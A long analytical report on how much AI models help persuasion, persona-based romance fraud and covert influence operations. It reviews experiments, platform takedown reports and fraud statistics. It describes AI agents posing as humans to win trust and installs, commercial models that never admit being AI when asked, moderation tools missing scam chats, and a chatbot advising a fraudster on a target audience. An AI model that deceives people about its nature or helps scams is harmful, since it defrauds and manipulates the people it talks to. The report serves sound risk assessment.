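The claims did not have to be true to persuade participants. Their impressions of whether a partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A fraudster or propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy therefore loses little persuasiveness, at least in a 15-minute conversation where nobody checks the claims.

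However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's average conversation, a rise of 54%, so coached debaters must have averaged only four or five. They still tied with a model that made 12, so they presumably chose better claims or used them better.

Evidence from conversations about conspiracy theories also suggests that a model can be brief and still persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling the model to be concise halved how much it wrote and cut the number of claims it made by a third. Belief in the conspiracy still fell by 13.8 points, which was not detectably less than with the normal version. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Some relevant facts seem to be necessary, but the benefit of adding more is less certain. The concise model still wrote nearly 600 words per conversation,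 while Hackenburg's restricted model wrote about 350, which may have been short enough to make it less persuasive.

The model restricted to human speed and length is probably the better guide to what a persona could do in private messages. A persona that answers in one second with 300 words of evidence won't pass as human for long, and participants rated the restricted model as more human-like. It performed about as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, roughly twice as far as random online workers did. Comparing results across two experiments is only approximate, but it suggests an uplift of about 5 points for an ordinary operator, down from 8 with no restriction.

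Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive conversations are than written messages. The Levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a large advantage for conversations, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage. If Argyle's result is typical, an operator who can't keep up with private messages may be nearly as persuasive using only public posts.

### Donations

The fourth experiment tested whether the models could also persuade people to give money. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model an extra 21.3 pence, more than three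 times as much.

The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is more certain. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. But the medium may not have suited the canvassers, who could not, for example, paste in prepared text or use their voices.

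A donation to Save the Children still differs from a payment to a persona. The charity is famous, and participants were giving away money they had just received, without having to trust their partner with it. A fraudster has to persuade people to send their own money, usually far more than a pound, to somebody they have never met.

The experiment also shows why a model's success at changing opinions is a poor guide to whether it can get people to donate. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers examined whether the conversations that changed people's opinions most also got them to act, for example by signing petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the two effects can be uncorrelated, and the fact-heavy style that worked best on opinions was less effective at getting people to act. They therefore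 told the fundraising model to concentrate on what a donation would achieve. A lone operator who only asked an assistant to be persuasive might not get the right style for either purpose.

Changing people's beliefs doesn't necessarily make them spread those beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. Models told to promote the theory raised belief in it, as an earlier version of the paper had reported. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the promotion had little effect on what they wrote, while debunking had a large effect. This is a problem for influence operators who hope converts will pass the message on. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the conspiracies, and telling other models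 to say only accurate things made them much less persuasive.

Most of the effects on opinion also faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered participants in the donation experiment a second £1, about four and a half months after the first, neither the model's appeal nor the canvassers' made a detectable difference.

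How long persuasion lasts matters much more to an influence operator than to a fraudster. A fraudster who collects the money the same day doesn't need the effect to last, except to sell a second month's subscription. An operator who wins people over in January for an autumn election may keep about a seventh of the effect. Repeated conversations with the persona might sustain it, but these experiments did not test that.

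### Hidden arguments over eight weeks

A persona that argues with followers may lose them, so an influence operator may prefer to mention politics only occasionally. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a version of this approach on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while others used an ordinary chatbot. Some of the second group then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

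Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. These points measure the share of people choosing an answer, not distance along a 0 to 100 scale, so the 21 is not directly comparable with Hackenburg's 13.

The experiment is a good test of what happens when nobody has agreed to a political conversation. But the result may be weak more because the chatbot had few chances to argue than because its arguments were unpersuasive. People who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets probably don't bring up economic policy often, and the hidden version could argue only when they did. A persona can choose the subject, as Emily Hart did every day. However, the chatbot had eight weeks with people who were already using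 it, which is better access than most new personas get.

Hidden persuasion may work better for selling, because a shopper has already raised the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the products were sponsored. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to buy things. But the participants were picking a book that they would receive, which is very different from paying a stranger for her company.

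Experiments with undisclosed AI personas on real platforms would be more informative, but they are hard to justify ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of covert AI agents in one such experiment, which ended early.

### A week with a false friend

In a romance scam, persuasion comes after days or weeks of friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues studied this by interviewing people who had worked in scams and running an experiment.

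Of the 145 insiders the researchers interviewed, 115 were low-level workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds, most of them victims of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five people who had lost money. The 87% share of labour for systematised conversation comes from the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and may well differ elsewhere.

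In interviews that began in late 2024, all 34 insiders asked about AI said their scam operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers mostly used it to polish their wording, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Nobody described a scam in which a model handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. Senior staff always took over when it was time to get the money.

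A lone operator has no captive workforce, so a model too expensive for a scam compound could still be good value for a student who has 40 minutes a day to spend on the scheme.

The researchers recruited participants mainly from a university community and told them the study was about how relationships form online. Each participant spent a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which participants also believed was a person. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

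Participants trusted the AI agent more than the human (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, while the reliability scores were too close to rule out chance. Participants also sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as an unusually good listener. For the app request, 46% did what the agent asked, compared with 18% for the human.

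Only 22 of the 32 people who started completed the week, so the compliance rates of 46% and 18% represent ten people and four. The two partners also recommended different apps and gave different excuses. The human suggested a puzzle game and the agent a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. The trust scores are better evidence because each participant rated both partners and the scores used more information than a count of who complied.

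The human partners may have been easy to outperform. They took part as one of their normal work duties, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked the experience and desperation of real scammers. They are a poor substitute for professional scammers but perhaps a fair one for a beginner working alone, although a beginner hoping to make money would probably try harder.

Besides giving the agent a backstory, the researchers built software around its models to handle timing, memory and a casual texting style, because an ordinary assistant's replies would have been too quick, long and tidy. A lone operator who copies replies from an assistant gets the attentive wording but has to manage the timing, memory and style by hand.

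When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, which is plausible because nearly everyone who had felt suspicious during the week had decided that the agent was human. Even so, the conversations evidently contained clues. A friend or bank employee may raise the same possibility with a real target before any money moves.

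An ethics board approved the deception on the condition that the risks were minimal. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, banned links, pictures and calls, set up keyword alerts, and had staff review the chats twice a day. Immediately afterwards, they told participants the truth and let them delete their data. These precautions were right, but they made the experiment much milder than a scam, with no romance, no money and only one week to build trust.

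Gressel and colleagues also tested whether the companies' safeguards would hinder an operator. Three commercial models playing a human character never disclosed that they were AI, although the researchers asked each one 100 times. Three moderation tools failed to identify romance scams in 250 invented conversations because the early messages are friendly and not harmful in themselves. The researchers reported these results to the companies in August 2025. Newer models may be stricter, as GPT-5.2 was about conspiracies, but it will always be hard for a filter to distinguish a scammer from a real friend when the messages are kind.

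### Paid listeners and strangers in a feed

Nearly all these experiments guaranteed the persuader an audience, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion does the same. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand says that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is a high bar.

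There is little good evidence on how many people would engage. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), which summarises a feature in the journal *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. That is about 0.9%, and it comes from a second-hand account. If it were right, a model's lead of 8.2 points over an ordinary persuader would shrink to 0.07 points when averaged over everybody approached:

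average gain = share who talk × gain per conversation = 0.009 × 8.2 ≈ 0.07 points

A persona might do considerably better, because many people who would refuse to discuss politics with a machine will write to an attractive stranger. But the people who write may mostly be those who already agree with the persona, as was the case with Emily Hart.

The cost of reaching people also reduces chatbots' advantage. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, counted both steps of persuasion, getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that, with the first step included, chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An operator with $1,000 would therefore persuade 13 to 21 people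 where a conventional campaign would persuade ten, a real gain but one that will seldom decide an outcome.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to models that beat expert persuaders in experiments, yet there is no evidence of this power in the real world. This absence is evidence against a dramatic effect, but only weak evidence against a modest one, because a shift of a point or two would be almost impossible to detect without a control group, and covert operators don't publish their results.

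Guaranteed listening is less of a problem when the evidence is applied to fraud, because people who write to a persona have chosen to do so. However, the evidence does not cover payments of a realistic size. The experiments measured pence from a bonus and the installation of a free app, both requested within a week of first contact. A person deciding whether to send $500 has more reason to hesitate and more time to change their mind. If the ratio of 46 to 18 held for payments, an operator who converts 1% of correspondents unaided would convert about 2.5% with a model, but the ten people who installed an app are far too few to support that estimate.

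## What takedown reports show about reach

Most persuasion trials provide an audience, but real operators have to find their own. The best public evidence of how often they succeed comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or AI company describes a network or account it has removed. If production limits small operations, those that use AI to publish far more should usually reach more people. If distribution limits them, extra output should make little difference, and the operations with real audiences should mostly be those that had a broadcaster, a news outlet or an advertising budget to distribute their material.

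### Eighteen influence operations

The first nine rows of the table come from Anthropic's report of September 2026. The other nine come from OpenAI: two from *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), four from its February report, one from *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and two from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

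| Operation | Operator | Main use of the model | Output | Breakout category | Evidence of a real audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African radio | One coordinator in a Russian state operation | Content, managing staff | Daily scripts and posts | Four | Existing FM station, local news outlets |
| Bangladesh | One man | Content, software | 1,500 headlines, 300 stories | Three | None beyond the channels that carried it |
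| Iran | Three state institutions | Planning, content | Manuals, personas, posts | Three | Sympathetic channels shared it |
| United Arab Emirates | One user working for officials | Planning, content | About 300 influencer accounts, dossiers, speeches | Three | None confirmed |
| French agency | Advertising company | Content | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Two | Little engagement |
| Malaysia | Istanbul technology company | Software, content | About 1,000 X accounts, a fake news site | Two | Only the operator's own figures |
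| Iranian opposition | At least four media staff | Content, conversation | Cloned account, videos, Instagram networks | Two | Unknown |
| Kenya | One user | Content | Batches of 50 tweets | One | None |
| Russian state media | Four users | Content | Articles, captions, scripts | Not rated | Established outlets |
| Dark Clark | Russian group with local staff | Internal reports | Research, forged documents | Five | Operators said news outlets used their stories |
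| Bogus Bylines | Iranian group | Content | Almost 100 articles | Four | Real outlets published them |
| Trolling Stone | Users in several countries | Content | Articles, comments | Four (low end) | Regional news outlets, very little on Facebook |
| No Bell | One user with a manager | Content | Articles, Facebook posts | Four (low end) | African news sites, one page with 3,000 followers |
| Fish Food | Russian media network | Content | Posts, batches of comments | Three (top end) | 1.4 million Telegram subscribers |
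| Burke Institute | Group of Russian users | Content | Promotional posts | Three (low end) | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Tech and Tariffs | Group of Chinese users | Content | Comments, cartoons | One | Little or none |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Team at a Chinese company | Content | Comments, images | Not rated separately | Little |
| Cyber special operations | Hundreds of Chinese staff | Editing reports | Over 50,000 posts by one unit | Not rated | Under 0.3% of posts did well |

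Only two of the 18 rows, the Bangladeshi man and the Kenyan user, appear to involve lone operators. Neither is known to have found an audience beyond the accounts that posted the material. Four other rows also involve a single user, but each user had an organisation behind them. The No Bell user, for example, pasted in edits and feedback from a manager.

Two failures are weak evidence about lone operators in general. If one lone operator in ten built a real audience, two picked at random would both fail 81% of the time. The other 16 operations are still useful evidence, because they had more money and staff than a lone operator and many of them also struggled to find readers.

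### Where the audiences came from

The Central African operation already had an audience. Its user, a Russian speaker in Bangui, had Claude write pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded in 2017, before Claude existed. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles, and recommended which employees to dismiss. This probably saved office work, but it did not bring the station its listeners. Anthropic found that, among its nine cases, the operations with the widest authentic reach were those whose material state media distributed by radio or television.

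Items from established outlets don't always reach a large audience. Anthropic matched the Russian state-media users' text to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

The French agency, LKM Company, had no comparable outlet. It used a single Claude account to fill about 70 invented local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. It gave each site a matching X account and used more than 250 other accounts to post comments. The articles took different political sides in different countries, presumably because different clients were paying. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement.

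Anthropic says it stopped the agency before the agency could build an audience, so the low engagement may partly reflect a lack of time. But the agency created most of its X accounts in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least four months. That may be too short for the sites to climb the search rankings, which was one of the agency's aims, but it is long enough to show that thousands of articles don't attract readers quickly.

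The Malaysian platform is a better test of strategic advice. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, used Claude to build software that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The software also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. No other operation selected audiences on this scale, yet Anthropic found no sign that the material reached authentic communities. The company's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but some of these may have come from the company itself, because its software let users set how many artificial views an account should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister.

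The failure is weak evidence about the value of targeting, because the company was still looking for customers and few clients had used its targeting system. It registered its fake news site only in May 2026, and Anthropic found no evidence that it won the contract it wanted with Malaysia's communications regulator.

China's "cyber special operations" provide the largest sample of posts. An official asked ChatGPT to polish a status report in which his unit counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. At that rate, someone who published 300 stories could expect fewer than one to get that much engagement. OpenAI could not check the unit's figures, but officials reporting to their superiors have little reason to understate their success. The unit used both human staff and AI models, so the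 rate is evidence about the value of posting in volume, whether people or models produce the posts.

### Invented experts in real newspapers

Among the operations that didn't own an outlet, those that reached the most people got other outlets to publish their articles. No Bell's user wrote articles that news sites published under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. One of No Bell's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none, so the news sites probably gave the operation most of its readers. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, typically got fewer than ten reactions to its Facebook posts, but regional news outlets ran some of its articles.

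The Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines worked on a larger scale, using ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real outlets then published under false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

This is the best evidence in the table that content can sometimes secure its own distribution. An editor who accepts an article puts it in front of the outlet's readers, and editors are more likely to accept a competent article in good English than a clumsy one. A lone operator who writes poorly could therefore gain a good deal from a model's help. But OpenAI could not establish how Trolling Stone got its articles accepted, and none of these reports shows how many people read the planted articles or how many a competent human writer could have placed. Planting articles would also be of little use to somebody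 like Sam, because newspapers rarely send readers to a stranger's subscription page.

Dark Clark, the operation OpenAI rated highest, relied least on AI-written propaganda. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two October operations four and five out of six, and had not previously reported a campaign it considered high-impact. Dark Clark's Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center through an invented woman, "Mia Clark". They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

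The centre also had real employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of its published work seems to have been their own research, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, although the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. A synthetic persona was enough to manage these people remotely, but the operation still had to recruit them, which would be difficult for a student with no budget.

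### Why Bangladesh outranks the French agency

The ratings in the table are a poor guide to audience size. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic found no wider audience for them and could not identify all the channels that carried them. The French agency, with 70 sites and more than 300 X accounts, is in Category Two. So is the Malaysian platform, which Anthropic put there because its material had appeared on several platforms without reaching authentic communities.

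By that reasoning, the Bangladeshi operation arguably belongs in Category Two as well, because one man could have opened accounts on three platforms in an afternoon. This would not apply if the channels belonged to other people with followers of their own. Category Three also includes Fish Food, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers.

The higher categories have a similar weakness. An article on a news site can raise an operation to Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, as may have happened with Trolling Stone. The scale helps show whether outsiders picked up the material, but a rise from Two to Three may mean only that the operator opened more accounts.

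### Follower counts from Meta

Platforms can see followers and advertising payments, which AI companies usually can't see. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives both for nine networks that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram, mostly in the first half of the year. The follower totals below add Meta's separate counts for Facebook and Instagram, so they count some people twice.

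| Origin and main targets | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Followers | Spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: several countries | 1,263 | 280,500 | $100 |
| France and Spain: France and French-speaking Africa | 38 | 189,600 | $21,400 |
| Iran: Azerbaijan | 118 | 100,800 | None reported |
| Iran: United States | 35 | 79,400 | None reported |
| Russia: Eastern Europe, Middle East, Africa | 41 | 64,600 | $27,600 |
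| Iran: Africa | 48 | 17,400 | None reported |
| Russia: Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | $1,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria: Europe and United States | 88 | 500 | None reported |
| Russia: mainly France (Burke Institute) | 24 | 400 | $6,400 |

Meta traced the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network to one Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, who may have been a third lone operator. The network used language models to write articles for local news sites in about ten countries and published them under the names of invented journalists. Its Instagram accounts had about 500 followers in total. If the expatriate worked alone, he was able to produce material for about ten countries but found few readers in any of them.

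The Iranian network aimed at Americans is the best evidence against the sceptics. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, ran political meme accounts, and invited real journalists and politicians to collaborate. With 35 accounts and no reported advertising, they gained about 79,400 followers. Personas can therefore build a following without a newspaper or an advertising budget. But Meta doesn't say how long this took, how many people worked on it, or how many followers were genuine, and only some of the content was AI-generated. The Israeli network's larger following is weaker evidence, because it used automated accounts to make its main ones look popular.

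The advertising figures suggest that what an operator promotes can matter more than how much it spends. The French and Spanish network spent about 11 cents per follower, and the Burke Institute about $16. The first network promoted locally branded pages with patriotic themes, which had more obvious appeal than the Burke Institute, a fake think tank with an index of national sovereignty. This gives some support to the view that strategic advice matters, but some advertisements may not have been meant to gain followers, and there is no evidence that a model chose either approach.

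This evidence can't be used to compare operations with and without AI, because Meta found generative AI in every influence network it described, from simple profile pictures to automated production of text and video. Comparing these networks with those of earlier years wouldn't isolate AI's effect either, since Meta's detection methods have also changed. Operators were already paying for reach before AI became common. *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an outside tally of Meta's disclosures from 2018 to 2025, lists confirmed spending for 156 of 214 operations, totaling more than $22.7 million.

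### Removals of scam accounts

The figures for fraud are much larger but less informative about reach. Meta removed about 575,000 mass-produced Facebook accounts, made mainly in Pakistan and left dormant, probably for later use in scams. Most had posted little or nothing, so they can't have reached many people. In 2025 Meta also removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The report gives no figures for how many of the advertisements used AI or how much money they made.

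A separate network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages did use AI-generated pictures to attract comments in Facebook groups. Its operators told people who responded that they had won a prize, then asked them for a fee. Meta linked the core operators to Nigeria. This network also relied on an existing audience, the groups' members. AI made the pictures easier to produce, but Meta gives no figures for victims or losses.

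Fraud can also spread through recommendations. About 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, impersonated charities and posted distressing videos that reached people without the accounts needing many followers. Meta doesn't attribute these videos to AI. An upsetting picture of an injured dog may reach people this way when a false political story can't.

Meta also says that AI has not automated fraud from end to end. The remaining obstacles include setting up believable ways to receive money and moving that money without losing the victim's trust. A persona operator who uses an ordinary subscription site avoids some of these problems but depends on the site's permission.

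### One site before and after AI

The best evidence on how AI changed a real influence operation comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original and the published articles sometimes included the model's notes about its instructions.

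Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The baseline was the site's busier months, because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the change and including them would have exaggerated the gain. The range of subjects also widened. The average score on a standard measure of how evenly an article's content is spread across topics rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. Coverage of international news, crime and guns increased, and the rise for crime and guns remained after accounting for articles about Ukraine and Israel.

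The researchers tested persuasion by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

Before it used the model, the site copied its stories. Copying takes almost no time, so time saved on writing can't easily explain why the site went on to publish more than twice as many. The operators may have automated the whole process, since they also used the model to score possible stories by importance. They may also have added staff or decided to publish more. AI more plausibly explains the wider range of subjects, because a model could translate Russian state media and give ordinary news reports the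 required slant, which copying could not do.

Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the site before and after the change. The site's greatest known successes were a dozen or more carefully invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated one about President Zelenskyy buying yachts. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper to people who came to read the invented stories. That may have helped, but it was still the network that distributed the stories.

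### What the companies miss

The selection of cases biases the evidence in both directions. AI companies prefer to report notable cases, which should exaggerate the typical reach. But they often stop operations before the material is ready and can't track what has already gone out, and platforms also try to intervene early, so the reports can also understate reach. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a Romanian network removed before it had built an audience among real communities.

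Early removal can't explain all of the failures. The Burke Institute's operators registered its website in February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI announced their ban, but their social media posts still typically got few views. The Chinese campaigns against dissidents had been running since at least 2023. Both operations had far more time to find an audience than the French agency did, and more people than a lone operator has.

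Some successful operators may never appear in these reports. Someone who built a large following using a model on their own computer would leave no prompts for an AI company to find. Someone who asked a chatbot for marketing advice and used it well might look like any other small business. The companies probably miss the most competent operators more often than the careless ones, though nobody knows by how much.

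This gap is widest for persona fraud. None of the 18 operations in the table was a synthetic persona run for profit. The scams that OpenAI described in February were organised businesses, such as Date Bait and a group that posed as law firms offering to recover money for earlier victims. The fake lawyers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages. They may have taken thousands of dollars from some victims, but OpenAI could not verify the sums. A student selling pictures of an invented nurse asks a chatbot for much the same help as the owner of a legal virtual influencer, so an AI company would have trouble telling them apart.

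## What incident databases and fraud statistics can and cannot show

Victims and journalists sometimes notice persona frauds that AI companies have missed. Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, while police and consumer agencies add up the losses people report. Both figures have risen quickly, but AI making operators more successful is only one of several possible explanations.

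### How the databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database is a public archive built mainly from news reports. Anyone can submit a report, and people are encouraged to do so even when they doubt that the event qualifies. Editors accept or reject each submission under rules that have grown over time, because they started without a settled definition of AI. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe the contents as "harms or near harms". Submissions that don't qualify stay in the queue as "issues".

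The editors also search for incidents themselves, which can change the totals substantially. The database's *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026, of which 25 concern political influence, up from 16 in the previous three months. Atherton had searched back through Kosovo's local news after seeing reports of fake election videos there, and 14 of the 25 entries are about Kosovo. Without them, the number would have fallen to 11. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

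The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify what the articles report.

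In early December 2026, nine of 17 recent entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* were hazards. They included a warning from Elon Musk about human extinction and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes.

The monitor can also count the same thing twice. Its software tries to merge similar events, but articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. A story like Emily Hart's, which WIRED broke in April and a podcast revisited in August, could easily appear more than once. The OECD's July entry *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) has the same software-generated title as an entry from April. Entries also differ greatly in scale. The July entry covers more than 22,000 complaints because it includes the FBI's figure for a whole year of AI-related losses, while another entry in the same list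 covers one fake picture of two Korean actors.

### Counts and trends

The AI Incident Database has more than doubled in about two years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed just over 750 incidents, and by the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached 1,618. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

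Atherton counted 22 new entries for scams and impersonation from February to April 2026 and 27 from May to July. Their share of all new entries fell slightly, from 20% to 18%. Only 11 of the 27 are dated within those three months, and one is from 2020.

The share of incidents counted as fraud also depends on who classifies them. Researchers at the news site Cybernews classified 132 of the database's 346 entries for 2025 (38%) as fraud, according to Voice&Data. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the same database, lists 329 incidents under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". A page of the AI Incident Database itself shows 193 under that heading. Neither count has a date, so some of the difference may reflect growth in the database.

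The OECD's total is far larger. It rose from about 17,048 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was dated 16 September 2026 to about 19,565 when the newest was dated 2 December, or about 33 new entries a day. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the total may be growing partly because journalists are writing more about AI.

Press coverage of a trend can also inflate the apparent evidence for it. In February 2026, Atherton described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and The Guardian covered that analysis in an article the same month. A monitor that collects incidents from news reports could then count the article as new evidence of the trend.

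### The role that entries give to AI

The 27 scam entries from May to July 2026 are a small sample for testing whether the database records advice. The table sorts them by title, along with four entries from the November to January batch that are closer to persona fraud: two romance scams, a group of fake pastors asking for donations, and deepfake influencers selling wellness products on TikTok.

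| AI's role, judging by the title | 27 scams | 4 persona entries |
|---|---|---|
| Images, video or voice | 24 | 3 |
| Text or chat | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic advice | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear, or software of an unstated kind | 3 | 1 |

This result is only illustrative. The titles are short, and an editor will usually put the most striking tool in them. Both romance scams, for example, must have involved many messages, some of which a model may have written. Most of the 27 scams also impersonated real people, such as Mark Carney or the consumer journalist Martin Lewis, and a scammer who does that has less need of advice about what sort of character to invent. Even if the 27 were a random sample, finding no advice among them would be compatible with a true rate of about one in ten.

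The AI Incident Database can record advice when someone sees the conversation. Four entries in the same batch concern people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT about violent crimes, including a mass shooting in Florida and a school stabbing in Finland. Police usually examine a suspect's phone after a stabbing, but nobody does this when a man has spent $20 a month on a fake nurse persona. The public knows about Gemini's advice to Sam only because he gave WIRED the transcript.

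Even then, the OECD entry on Emily Hart leaves out the advice. It labels the AI system's task "Content generation", and neither its summary nor its explanation mentions that Gemini recommended the audience. The three articles behind the summary may not have mentioned the advice, or the model may have omitted it. The monitor also has a label for chatbots, which some entries carry alongside "Content generation", but it wouldn't show whether a chatbot had picked the audience or written the captions.

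The explanation also describes Gemini's outputs as "central to the deception and monetization", but a language model wrote that sentence without comparing the operation with one run without AI. The OECD's definition requires only that AI led to the harm, so an entry can meet it even if the operator would have earned just as much without AI.

### Official figures for fraud losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists losses of $8.65 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance fraud. It also has a category for AI-related complaints, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, including $632 million from investment fraud and $19 million from romance fraud. About $5 million of the romance figure seems to come from callers who posed as relatives in distress, some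 of them using cloned voices.

A complaint goes into this category if it mentions AI. This could include a complaint from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading platform", even if the fraudster never used a model. The category also misses every victim who had no reason to mention AI. A cloned voice or a glitching video call may reveal that AI was used, but a well-written message looks like any other. Victims also have no way of knowing whether a model advised the fraudster, for example to pose as a friendly nurse from Buffalo.

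The gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses would look the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI, so the FBI is wrong to cite it as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That claim is probably right for romance scams, though, because all 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Among victims who reported AI-assisted romance scams to the FBI, only about one in 30 mentioned AI if scammers used it in 80% of the reported romance cases, but more than half did if scammers used it in 5%.

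A simple comparison of losses doesn't settle much either.

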